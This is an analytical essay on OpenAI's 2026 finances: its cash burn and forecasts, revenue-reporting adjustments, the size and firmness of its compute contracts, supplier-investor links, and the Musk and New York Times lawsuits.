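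OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of March, up from $40 billion in December, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports*. The December total fits the leaked accounts, in which cash alone made up almost half of just over $50 billion in assets. The Next Web attributes the increase to the $122 billion funding round in March. But holdings rose by $33 billion after a burn of $3.7 billion, so only about $37 billion can have come from sources not counted in the burn, including the round. Most of the round must have arrived after March or taken some form other than cash and securities.

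At the first quarter's pace, $73 billion would have lasted almost five years, but OpenAI expects to use cash much faster. 鲍, in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*, summarises a presentation that the Financial Times obtained in September. In it, OpenAI forecast negative free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for equipment and buildings, of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. That averages about $56 billion a year, nearly four times the annual pace of the first quarter. At that rate the $73 billion would last about 16 months. 鲍 reports that the money from the March round could run out as early as 2028.

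These figures explain why OpenAI sought more money from investors despite having so much cash. By November it had completed the first $11 billion of another private round, The Straits Times reports.

Forecasts of when OpenAI will stop losing money have hardly moved from the 2030 date reported in January. Briefs' *OpenAI Lost $3.7 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors not to expect positive cash flow until around 2030. In *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 张 (2026) reports an internal forecast of breaking even in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. The documents described by Fortune in 2025 already projected an operating loss of about three-quarters of revenue in 2028, so large losses in 2026 do not by themselves show that the plan has failed.

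Estimates of the cash needed to get there have been less stable. In the January coverage, the figure was more than $115 billion by 2029. In May, OpenAI forecast a shortfall of $305 billion over the five years to 2030, and by September the forecast had fallen to $278 billion. The periods end a year apart, but that alone probably doesn't explain the increase of more than $160 billion since January.

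The September forecast also depends on revenue rising from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77 per cent a year. Forecast revenue over the five years totals about $840 billion, so if sales were 10 per cent below forecast each year and spending did not change, the shortfall would grow by $84 billion, to $362 billion. OpenAI could reduce the shortfall by spending less, to the extent that its computing contracts allow. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) similarly says that the $852 billion valuation is based on the assumption that OpenAI will break even in cash before its infrastructure obligations peak.

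### The case that the losses are an investment

An AI company pays to train a model before it can sell it. US accounting rules generally require the company to record research spending as an expense in the year it does the work, even if the model earns money later. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on training this year, and next year the model brings in $15 billion after the cost of serving customers, a $5 billion gain on the training cost. If the company also spends $30 billion next year on a successor, it reports a $15 billion loss for that year. On this view, OpenAI loses money because it keeps making larger investments, and it will become profitable when research spending grows more slowly than sales.

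The leaked accounts give this argument some support. In 2025 OpenAI had $5.6 billion left after cost of revenue, a gross margin of 43 per cent, so growth in sales did not have to deepen the losses. Research spending alone exceeded revenue, and a large enough cut to it would have removed most of the operating loss. Edwards thinks OpenAI could become profitable by cutting research and marketing while also raising prices or finding new sources of revenue.

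New models have also brought in new revenue. Annualised revenue rose by about 20 per cent in July, when OpenAI released a new generation, and the strong third quarter followed. Some free users may become profitable too. OpenAI started showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, and by August, Landymore notes, the advertising business was on track for $1 billion a year. That is about 2 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue.

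One rough test is whether each year's gross profit repays the previous year's research. OpenAI's gross profit of $5.6 billion in 2025 covered 71 per cent of the $7.8 billion it spent on research in 2024. For 2026, revenue of $36 billion at the first quarter's gross margin of 39 per cent would give a gross profit of about $14 billion, before sales and administrative costs, or 73 per cent of the research bill for 2025. The test understates the return on research that pays off slowly, and a model may earn money for longer than a year. But if OpenAI's models paid for themselves as quickly as the one in the example, the percentages would be above 100.

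### The case that the losses are structural

The opposing argument is that OpenAI cannot stop making these investments. Edwards, who thinks profits are possible, concedes that research would be the hardest to cut because AI companies keep their customers only by offering the best models. In that case, training is a running cost and belongs in any calculation of profit, because OpenAI would soon lose its customers without it.

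The figures do not yet show a steady fall in research spending as a share of revenue. It fell from 211 per cent in 2024 to 147 per cent in 2025, but for the first quarter of 2026 张 gives research spending of $8.6 billion, which is 151 per cent of revenue. The investment case depends on this share falling well below 100 per cent.

Even without any research spending, OpenAI would have made an operating loss of $1.7 billion in 2025, because sales, marketing and administration cost more than its gross profit. The same calculation gives a loss of about $0.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026. As a share of revenue, this loss fell from 26 per cent in 2024 to 13 per cent in 2025 and about 12 per cent in early 2026, so OpenAI was getting closer to covering all its costs except research. Some of the marketing spending is an investment in future customers, though OpenAI would have to show that they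 stay.

Falling prices could undo that progress. 张 reports that in July OpenAI cut the prices of two new models, GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 per cent and Luna by 80 per cent. At a gross margin of 39 per cent, a service sold for $100 costs $61 to provide. After a 20 per cent price cut, it brings in $80 and leaves $19 instead of $39, so OpenAI would have to sell about twice as much to make the same gross profit. After an 80 per cent cut, OpenAI would lose $41 on each sale. This assumes that both models had average margins and that the cost of running them stayed the same. More efficient models could offset the cuts, but competition might force OpenAI to pass on those savings too.

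CBINEWS reports that OpenAI subsidises hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT without paying. The chatbot averaged 905 million weekly users in the first quarter, and by the autumn OpenAI had just over 100 million paying users, about a ninth of that number. An additional free user costs an ordinary software company almost nothing, but each answer from ChatGPT requires computing, so a popular free product can be expensive to run.

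Reports differ on whether OpenAI's gross margin is rising or falling. 张 reports a fall from 42 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in early 2026, whereas The Decoder reports a rise from 33 per cent to 39. The investment research firm Sacra also gives 33 per cent, and estimates that inference cost $8.4 billion in 2025, more than the $7.5 billion total cost of revenue in the audited accounts. Either the estimate is too high or OpenAI records some inference costs under another heading, perhaps including the cost of answers for free users. If so, the 43 per cent margin makes selling AI look more profitable than it is.

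The evidence up to the spring of 2026 favours the structural argument, because research spending was still growing as fast as revenue and the rest of the business did not cover its own costs. The third quarter is the best evidence against it, but it is unclear from the reports what the additional $4.1 billion was spent on. If most of it went on research, the rest of the business may have made a profit for the first time, but if most went on serving customers at the new prices, OpenAI grew by selling at a loss. A breakdown of costs in the prospectus would do much to settle the question.

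### The missing $20 billion of revenue

Revenue figures can mislead too. On 29 September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later the reported figure was about $50 billion, though OpenAI had not lost any customers. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explained that the higher figure was an attempt to give investors a number they could compare with Anthropic's.

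OpenAI and Anthropic record sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Anthropic's AI, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, under which the treatment depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the service. OpenAI reached the $70 billion figure by adding back revenue that its own accounts would not include.

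The $20 billion adjustment seems too large to be explained by partners' cuts alone. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16 per cent of what it earns through them. If OpenAI's partners took a similar cut and OpenAI left out only that cut, an adjustment of this size would require $125 billion of partner sales, far more than the $70 billion total. OpenAI must therefore record a much smaller share of these sales, or none of them in some cases.

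Adding back partner sales improves the margin without changing the loss, because the added revenue comes with an equal expense. Raising OpenAI's third-quarter revenue in the same proportion, from $10 billion to $14 billion, would change its margin from -109 per cent to -78 per cent on the same adjusted loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI's margins are comparable with Anthropic's only if partner sales are counted the same way for both.

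Even the lower figure, $50 billion, is a run-rate rather than a year's actual revenue. Run-rate usually means one month's sales multiplied by 12, so OpenAI would have taken in about $4.2 billion in September. At that level it would take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, less than the $13.6 billion it needs to add to the $22.4 billion earned by the end of September to meet its 2026 forecast of $36 billion. The run-rate suggests that the forecast is within reach if growth continues, but a month of unusually high sales would inflate the annual figure.

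The published run-rates are also hard to reconcile. Sacra reports annualised revenue of $40 billion in July, or about $3.3 billion for the month. If September revenue was $4.2 billion, August would account for only $2.5 billion of the quarter's $10 billion, even though revenue was growing rapidly. At least one of the run-rates must come from a different method, such as counting subscriptions at the end of the month.

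## How to size the compute commitments

OpenAI rents most of its computing capacity from cloud companies, which run the data centres. It has also announced very large orders for chips. The $1.4 trillion figure in the January coverage comes from these agreements.

Companies usually state the size of a data-centre project as the electrical power it will draw. One gigawatt is enough for about 750,000 homes, and in November 2025 OpenAI was aiming for 36 gigawatts by the end of the decade, according to Fortune (2025).

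### The main agreements

In late 2025 the venture capitalist Tunguz added up OpenAI's deals with seven suppliers and got $1.15 trillion. Broadcom and AMD announced their deals in gigawatts, so the dollar figures for those two are his own. A year later, AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $730.4 billion of signed contracts.

| Supplier | What OpenAI gets | Announced size | Term | Position in 2026 |
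|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Cloud capacity | $300 billion | Five years | 6 gigawatts contracted, mostly still in development |
| Microsoft | Cloud capacity | $250 billion | No public timetable | In force |
| Amazon | Cloud capacity | $138 billion | Eight years | Up from $38 billion |
| CoreWeave | Cloud capacity | About $22 billion | Several years | In force, partly cancellable |
| Cerebras | Capacity on Cerebras chips | About $20 billion | Deliveries to 2028 | New in 2026, partly cancellable |
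| Broadcom | Chips designed for OpenAI | 10 gigawatts, about $350 billion | To 2029 | 1.3 gigawatts planned for Broadcom's 2027 financial year |
| AMD | Chips | 6 gigawatts, about $90 billion | From 2026 | First gigawatt due to start in late 2026 |
| Nvidia | Chips and investment | 10 gigawatts, up to $100 billion invested | Letter of intent | Now a $30 billion shareholding |

Scott (2026) reports the Oracle contract's five-year term in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*. Most details of the other cloud deals come from 鲍 and 张's *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*, which reports that the larger Amazon contract includes 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

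The five cloud contracts make up all of AIStockWire's $730.4 billion, which excludes Broadcom, AMD and Nvidia. Tunguz's total consists of $540 billion for those three companies and $610 billion for cloud capacity, so OpenAI's signed cloud contracts grew by about $120 billion in a year. Amazon accounts for $100 billion of the growth and Cerebras for the rest.

Adding chip deals to cloud contracts can also count the same spending twice, because Oracle buys Nvidia chips for its data centres and recovers the cost through the fees it charges OpenAI. The $100 billion that Tunguz lists for Nvidia is doubtful too, because it matches the sum that Nvidia had offered to invest in OpenAI, which is money OpenAI would receive rather than pay.

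Stargate, the data-centre programme that OpenAI runs with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, also overlaps with the figures in the table. In September 2025 the partners announced five more American sites and put the cost at $400 billion. OpenAI pays for much of this capacity through the Oracle contract, so adding the $400 billion to Oracle's $300 billion would count much of the capacity twice.

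*OpenAI Cancels Stargate Expansion, Pivots to Cloud Leasing Ahead of IPO* reports that in 2026 OpenAI dropped a planned expansion of its main Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, after infrastructure failures and stalled negotiations, and was turning from building data centres to leasing capacity. The original campus went ahead. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that in November Oracle called Abilene nearly complete and said the next campus, in Shackelford, had all its permits.

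### From $1.4 trillion to $600 billion, and up again

Altman gave the $1.4 trillion figure in autumn 2025. He first described it as the total cost of ownership of just over 30 gigawatts, which normally covers both building and running the capacity, and later as commitments over eight years. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. That is less than half the earlier figure, but it covers about five years instead of eight.

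Tunguz's estimates suggest roughly how much of the $800 billion fall came from the shorter period. He spread his $1.15 trillion over the years to 2035 and placed about $650 billion of it, or 57 per cent, before the end of 2030. The same share of $1.4 trillion is about $790 billion. On that basis, some $610 billion of the fall came from leaving out later years, and only $190 billion from real cuts or from counting different things. Tunguz acknowledges that the timing is guesswork. If the schedule ended in 2033, as Altman's eight years implied, more of the spending would come before the end of 2030 and the real cut would look larger.

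OpenAI's cash forecasts from the same months do not suggest that it cut its computing plans. The Decoder reports that expected cash burn for 2026 to 2029 rose from $107 billion in the autumn 2025 forecast to $218 billion in the early 2026 one. A company that had just halved its computing plans would normally expect to use less cash, unless its sales forecast had also fallen sharply.

In July, OpenAI raised its projection to $750 billion by 2030, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A presentation from the same month gave $856 billion for "computing power and infrastructure". Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that February's figure referred to compute alone, so part of the increase may come from including infrastructure. If the two figures do cover the same categories, OpenAI reversed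 all of February's cut within five months, because $856 billion by 2030 is more than the $790 billion implied by the original $1.4 trillion.

### A $45 billion contract that could end in 90 days

A contract between two other companies shows how far a headline figure can exceed what the buyer must pay. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and the owner of the AI developer xAI, published its IPO prospectus in May 2026. According to the passage reproduced in Willison (2026), Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029, with a reduced fee in the first two months. Thirty-six months at the full rate would come to $45 billion, and Bloomberg's headline was *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

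Either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Three months of fees are $3.75 billion, about 8 per cent of the headline.

The firm amount was somewhat higher when the companies signed. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that neither side could give notice until about August 2026, which fits Musk's description of the deal as a 180-day lease. Six months at the full rate would cost $7.5 billion, less the early discount.

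Anthropic and SpaceX later enlarged the deal. Anthropic's October prospectus showed fees of about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. The maximum value was $84.5 billion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). The notice period stayed at 90 days, but the first date for giving notice moved to January 2027 for one part of the capacity and March 2027 for the other. Once those dates pass, the firm commitment at full delivery will be the 90 days of fees, which come to $9.3 billion, or 11 per cent of the maximum.

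SpaceX can leave too, so the clause protects Anthropic from paying for capacity it no longer wants but not from losing capacity it needs. Leaving would also put much of SpaceX's revenue at risk, since Anthropic provided 34.5 per cent of it in the third quarter, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*.

The short notice period also affected disclosure. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreement as a material contract. SpaceX cited the 90-day exit as its reason for leaving it out. OpenAI could make the same argument for any contract that it can leave quickly. Readers of its prospectus would then be most likely to see the full text of the contracts that are hardest for it to leave.

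### How firmly OpenAI is bound

OpenAI has not published its termination rights. AIStockWire found no cancellation terms in the public documents for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts, which matches the combined total of the Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon deals. The terms could be strict or lenient, and the best available evidence comes from the suppliers' accounts.

Listed suppliers report their backlog in SEC filings as "remaining performance obligations", meaning revenue that is under contract but not yet earned. US accounting rules let a supplier count only the enforceable part of a contract. If OpenAI could leave Oracle on 90 days' notice without a substantial penalty, Oracle could count only about three months of fees.

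Oracle appears to include far more. Its backlog jumped by $317 billion in the quarter to August 2025, when news of the OpenAI contract emerged. 鲍 and 张 report that it stood at $638 billion in mid-2026, and Mark (2026), in *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business*, gives a later total of $664 billion. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that about 45 per cent of its $625 billion commercial backlog came from OpenAI, which is about $281 billion. That exceeds the $250 billion agreement, presumably because the backlog includes older contracts.

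Oracle and Microsoft therefore seem to regard about $580 billion of OpenAI's future payments as enforceable. The ledger's $730 billion is a reasonable upper estimate for signed cloud contracts. Both figures are far below $1.4 trillion but far above what a set of 90-day agreements would produce, so OpenAI's main contracts are probably much firmer than Anthropic's with SpaceX.

Supplier backlog is limited evidence of what OpenAI will pay. OpenAI owes Oracle the fees only after Oracle delivers the capacity, and it can pay them only if it has the money. A supplier may also prefer renegotiating with a struggling customer to suing it. According to Mark, only 13 per cent of Oracle's backlog, or about $86 billion across all its customers, was due to become revenue within a year. Suppliers also often do not name their customers. Cape Fear Advisors point out that CoreWeave issued a press release announcing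 a contract with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but did not mention Anthropic in its SEC filings for 2026.

**Take-or-pay contracts.** CoreWeave describes its long-term contracts as take-or-pay, but AIStockWire classes the CoreWeave and Cerebras contracts, which total $42.4 billion, as partly cancellable. A contract can be both if, for example, the buyer must pay for all capacity delivered on time but can refuse capacity that arrives late. CoreWeave's total backlog was about $104 billion at the end of June, so OpenAI's contract made up at most about a fifth of it.

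The Oracle and Microsoft contracts probably belong close to this group because of the backlog evidence. Amazon's is harder to place, although its fixed sum and term suggest a similar agreement.

A signed lease binds a tenant before the building opens, unless the landlord fails to meet a condition such as obtaining finance or permits. In Abilene, the tenant is Oracle, which rents the campus from a developer and sells the capacity to OpenAI, so Oracle would still owe the rent if OpenAI stopped paying. AIStockWire keeps leases separate from cloud contracts because adding them together could count the same money twice.

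**Purchases that depend on milestones.** OpenAI's deal with AMD covers 6 gigawatts of chips in stages, starting with one gigawatt. Broadcom planned to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeno, the first chip it developed with OpenAI, in its 2027 financial year, or 13 per cent of the announced total. Broadcom warned that the timing would depend on land, power and finished buildings. OpenAI has good reason to order later batches only when it has space to install them, so the early stages are much firmer commitments than the full $440 billion that Tunguz assigns to the two suppliers.

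A letter of intent records a plan and usually does not oblige either side to complete it. Nvidia's September 2025 offer to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI was a letter of intent. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that the offer had become a $30 billion shareholding by early 2026. Dropping the other $70 billion did not break a contract.

**Options and unsigned plans.** The Abilene expansion was still under negotiation when OpenAI dropped it. OpenAI could just as easily abandon any part of the 36-gigawatt goal without a signed contract, although it may already have spent money on designs or land.

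### The bill against revenue

OpenAI can afford even a firm commitment if its revenue grows fast enough, and the July presentation has enough figures for a rough test. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030* reports the $856 billion alongside OpenAI's revenue forecast, which reaches $350 billion in 2030.

The reports do not break down the $856 billion by year. Tunguz's schedule starts too low, with OpenAI paying all seven suppliers $14 billion in 2026, less than it paid Microsoft alone in 2025. Suppose instead that OpenAI spends $60 billion in 2026 and that the bill grows by the same amount each year. Revenue would have to grow by 77 per cent a year to reach the 2030 forecast. At 50 per cent a year, a very fast rate for a company of this size, revenue would reach about half the forecast.

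| $ billion | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | 60 | 116 | 171 | 227 | 282 | 856 |
| Revenue growing 77% a year | 36 | 64 | 112 | 198 | 350 | 760 |
| Surplus or gap | -24 | -52 | -59 | -29 | +68 | -96 |
| Revenue growing 50% a year | 36 | 54 | 81 | 122 | 182 | 475 |
| Surplus or gap | -24 | -62 | -90 | -105 | -100 | -381 |

At the higher rate, OpenAI would need $164 billion by the end of 2029 and could then start to repay it. At the lower rate, the shortfall would reach $381 billion by the end of 2030 and would not be shrinking.

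These gaps leave out staff, marketing and every other cost besides computing. OpenAI's forecasts imply that those costs total about $262 billion over the five years, because the forecast cash shortfall is $278 billion while forecast revenue falls only $16 billion short of the computing bill. Adding $262 billion raises the two gaps to $358 billion and $643 billion. The larger gap is more than five times the March funding round.

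The calculation assumes OpenAI itself pays the whole $856 billion by 2030. Stan argues that partners finance much of the construction, which is how planned spending could rise between May and July while forecast cash burn fell. If so, OpenAI would have a smaller gap before 2030 but owe more in fees afterwards.

Slower growth would matter less if OpenAI could shrink the plan. For the gap at 50 per cent growth to be no larger than at 77 per cent, OpenAI would have to cut $285 billion, a third of the $856 billion total. About $330 billion would be due to Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Cerebras by 2030, assuming Tunguz's timing for Oracle and CoreWeave, an even spread for Amazon and the whole Cerebras contract. Microsoft's share could add anything from $98 billion, on Tunguz's timing, to the full $250 billion. The signed cloud contracts would account for $430 billion to $580 billion of the total,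 leaving $275 billion to $425 billion that OpenAI might be able to cut. A $285 billion cut is possible, but if Microsoft's payments fall early, OpenAI would have to cut everything outside those contracts, including chip orders and leases that may themselves be partly binding.

The latest figures show how quickly the timing of OpenAI's cash burn can change. In December the company expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80 per cent more than it had forecast, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). It expected to burn another $40 billion in 2027, when revenue would triple to about $105 billion. The two-year total of $85 billion is close to the $82 billion in The Decoder's early-2026 figures, but OpenAI was spending the money sooner, and its 2027 forecast relied on much faster growth than either case in the table.

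### Suppliers that are also investors

Some of the companies that sell capacity to OpenAI also provide the money to pay for it. Nvidia invested $30 billion in the round that closed in March. Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, of which $35 billion depends on conditions. Together they promised about two-thirds of the $122 billion round.

Critics call these arrangements circular because the money can return to the investor as sales. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in OpenAI, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker has spent a net $3 billion and received $10 billion of OpenAI shares. It also reports $10 billion of revenue. The sale is real, and OpenAI has chips to use, but investors can learn little from it about whether anyone else would have paid for them.

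AMD's arrangement works in the opposite direction, giving OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10 per cent of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the right in stages as it takes delivery of chips and as AMD's share price rises, with a top target of $600. At that price the shares would be worth $96 billion, more than the $90 billion Tunguz estimates for the chips. AMD's other shareholders would in effect have paid for OpenAI's purchase by accepting a smaller stake in a much more valuable company.

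The greater danger for someone buying OpenAI shares is that one event could damage several sources of support. If OpenAI's sales disappointed, Nvidia would lose orders, its stake in OpenAI would fall in value, and it would have less reason to invest again. A fall in AMD's share price could leave OpenAI without shares it might have sold to pay for chips.

The criticism is weaker when applied to OpenAI's whole business. Its revenue comes mainly from outside customers, and Microsoft and SoftBank provided only about 9 per cent of it in 2025. Supplier money also doesn't cover most of OpenAI's bills. Even if Amazon invested the full $50 billion, OpenAI would have to find the other $88 billion of its Amazon contract elsewhere. Suppliers in many industries lend to customers or invest in them, which becomes dangerous when a customer cannot get enough money from anyone else.

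### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI argues that computing capacity brings in revenue, a case Friar made in January 2026 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, a post on the company's website. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. In all three years, annualised revenue was roughly $10 billion per gigawatt. 鲍 and 张 report that in September OpenAI still considered its capacity very inadequate, even after raising its spending forecast.

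The steady ratio is consistent with OpenAI's argument but does not prove it. OpenAI may have bought capacity because demand was growing, and if so, extra capacity would bring in little once demand slowed. The ratio also leaves little room for profit. If the $300 billion Oracle contract covers all 6 gigawatts for five years, OpenAI will pay $10 billion a year for each gigawatt, about as much as its revenue per gigawatt. To earn more than it pays, it needs more efficient models, higher prices or a smaller share of capacity devoted to training.

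Friar also said that OpenAI limits its risk by relying on partners instead of owning data centres, keeping its contracts flexible and committing money in stages as demand appears. Events in 2026 partly support this. OpenAI dropped the Abilene expansion, and the Nvidia plan shrank by 70 per cent, with no reported penalty in either case. But neither was a signed supply contract, so these cases do not show that OpenAI could cut its payments to Oracle or Microsoft as easily.

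The two arguments also weaken each other. If each gigawatt brings in $10 billion a year, cancelling 5 gigawatts at Oracle's rate would save OpenAI $50 billion a year in fees but lose the same amount in revenue. The option to cancel would help most if the extra capacity were not bringing in the revenue that justified ordering it.

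## How to weigh the lawsuits

The sum a plaintiff demands is a poor guide to what a lawsuit will cost. Plaintiffs choose the figure, judges often dismiss part of a case before trial, and a court order that changes the company can do more damage than a payment. For each suit against OpenAI, an investor should ask what the plaintiff wants, how far the case has got, whether the worst outcome is a payment or such an order, and whether accountants would class a loss as probable, reasonably possible or remote.

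The stage of a lawsuit matters because courts test claims in steps. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and decides only whether the law offers a remedy. At summary judgment, the judge looks at the evidence and decides whether a trial is still needed. A weak case can therefore survive a motion to dismiss. A plaintiff who gets past summary judgment can usually bargain for a settlement.

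Investors can treat a possible payment like any other uncertain cost. A one-in-ten chance of paying $20 billion costs $2 billion on average, or about 0.2 per cent of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March. The effect of a court order is harder to express in dollars. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Taking Trademark Suit ‘Cameo’ Label Ban to Ninth Circuit* (2026), OpenAI appealed after a federal judge temporarily barred it in early 2026 from using the name "Cameo" for features of its video generator, Sora, during a trademark dispute. That order affected only a name, but other plaintiffs have asked courts to restrict how OpenAI tests its models, or to undo the restructuring that created its shares.

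### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's suit dominated the legal coverage in January, and OpenAI has since won it. Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), though Fortune (2025) puts the figure at around $45 million. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

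Musk mainly argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, which would have obliged OpenAI to use the money only for the purpose he gave it for. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's conversion immediately, but Fortune reported that she seemed inclined to block it if such a trust existed. In a court filing that October, OpenAI (2025) denied that one existed. It also argued that Musk had no standing, or legal right, to enforce such a trust, and that he had missed a three-year deadline for his fraud claims.

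In January, Musk was reported to be demanding $134 billion. By the trial in April and May 2026, he wanted the court to return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, unwind the restructuring, and remove Altman and Brockman, according to Snappr's *Musk v. Altman*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of 'Ambush' as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026) reports that OpenAI had complained weeks before the trial that he was changing his demands in a "legal ambush".

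On 18 May a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk had three years to sue and filed in 2024, so the outcome depended on what he knew, or should have known, by 2021, two years after OpenAI set up its for-profit arm.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. "The only question is WHEN they did it!" he wrote in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. An appeal will be difficult because the timing is a finding of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn those. According to Fortune (2026), the judge said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss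 the case on the spot.

Even if Musk won his appeal, he would probably face another trial before he could win any money. If he had a 10 per cent chance of reversing the ruling and then a 20 per cent chance of winning the full $150 billion, the expected cost would be $3 billion, or about 0.35 per cent of OpenAI's March valuation. Those odds are only illustrative, but OpenAI could fairly class a loss as remote, or as reasonably possible but unlikely.

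The verdict did not establish that the restructuring was lawful. The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable promise, and it did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Some of Musk's antitrust claims also survived the trial. In late May, his lawyers were preparing for an appeal and a possible second phase on those claims, according to Swift's *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (2026).

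Musk's AI company, xAI, has also been unsuccessful with a separate suit over trade secrets. A San Francisco judge dismissed it in June because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal the secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reports that xAI appealed and argued in August that the judge had set "an impossibly high bar" for such claims. Even if the appeal succeeds, xAI will still have to prove its case.

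### Why the restructuring matters more than the damages

If Musk had won $150 billion and nothing else, and OpenAI had to pay all of it, the payment would have been about 18 per cent of the company's March valuation. That would have been a severe loss, but a buyer who paid 18 per cent less for the shares would have been no worse off. OpenAI might also have negotiated to pay over several years or in shares.

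An order to unwind the restructuring would have left buyers unsure what they owned, because the restructuring created the kind of shares that OpenAI plans to sell to the public. A registration statement has to include a lawyer's opinion that the new shares will be validly issued. It is hard to see how a lawyer could give that opinion, or how banks could sell the shares even at a lower price, while a court was deciding whether to reverse the restructuring.

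The risk that a court would undo OpenAI's restructuring is greatest before a listing, because afterward a judge would have to weigh the harm to thousands of public shareholders. The May verdict therefore removed a larger obstacle to an IPO than the size of Musk's financial claim suggests, though an appeal remained possible.

California still has some power over OpenAI's structure. State attorneys general supervise charities, so California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not face the standing argument OpenAI used against Musk. His office investigated OpenAI's plans for a year and a half before the restructuring. It secured concessions on the use of charitable assets and on safety, and a commitment to stay in California, according to its statement, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The agreement is binding and requires an internal committee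 to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

If OpenAI broke that agreement, Bonta could ask a court to enforce it. A judge would be more likely to order OpenAI to comply than to cancel a restructuring that the state had accepted. Investors should still read the agreement closely, because it gives a regulator a say in how OpenAI releases its products.

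### The copyright cases in New York

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of articles without permission to build ChatGPT. A federal panel later combined the Times's suit with cases brought by other newspapers and by authors, and assigned them to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan.

Stein let the newspapers' main infringement claims go ahead in April 2025. That October, he refused to dismiss the authors' claim that ChatGPT's summaries of their novels infringed copyright. Both rulings came before he had weighed the evidence. OpenAI says it has since won two orders narrowing the claims, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

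The most important question is whether training a model on copyrighted work is fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original. Both sides have asked Stein to rule at summary judgment, but Stein had not done so as of 2 November 2026. On that date, Rijo counted 10.8 million works in the publishers' claims.

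OpenAI's supporters argue that training extracts patterns from a text and does not offer the text to readers. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports the publishers' reply that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles. Much depends on how ChatGPT affects the market for news. If a reader asks ChatGPT for the news and no longer visits the newspaper, the newspaper loses money even if the answer contains none of its sentences. It is disputed whether copyright law should count that kind of competition as harm, and OpenAI's supporters argue in several briefs that it should not.

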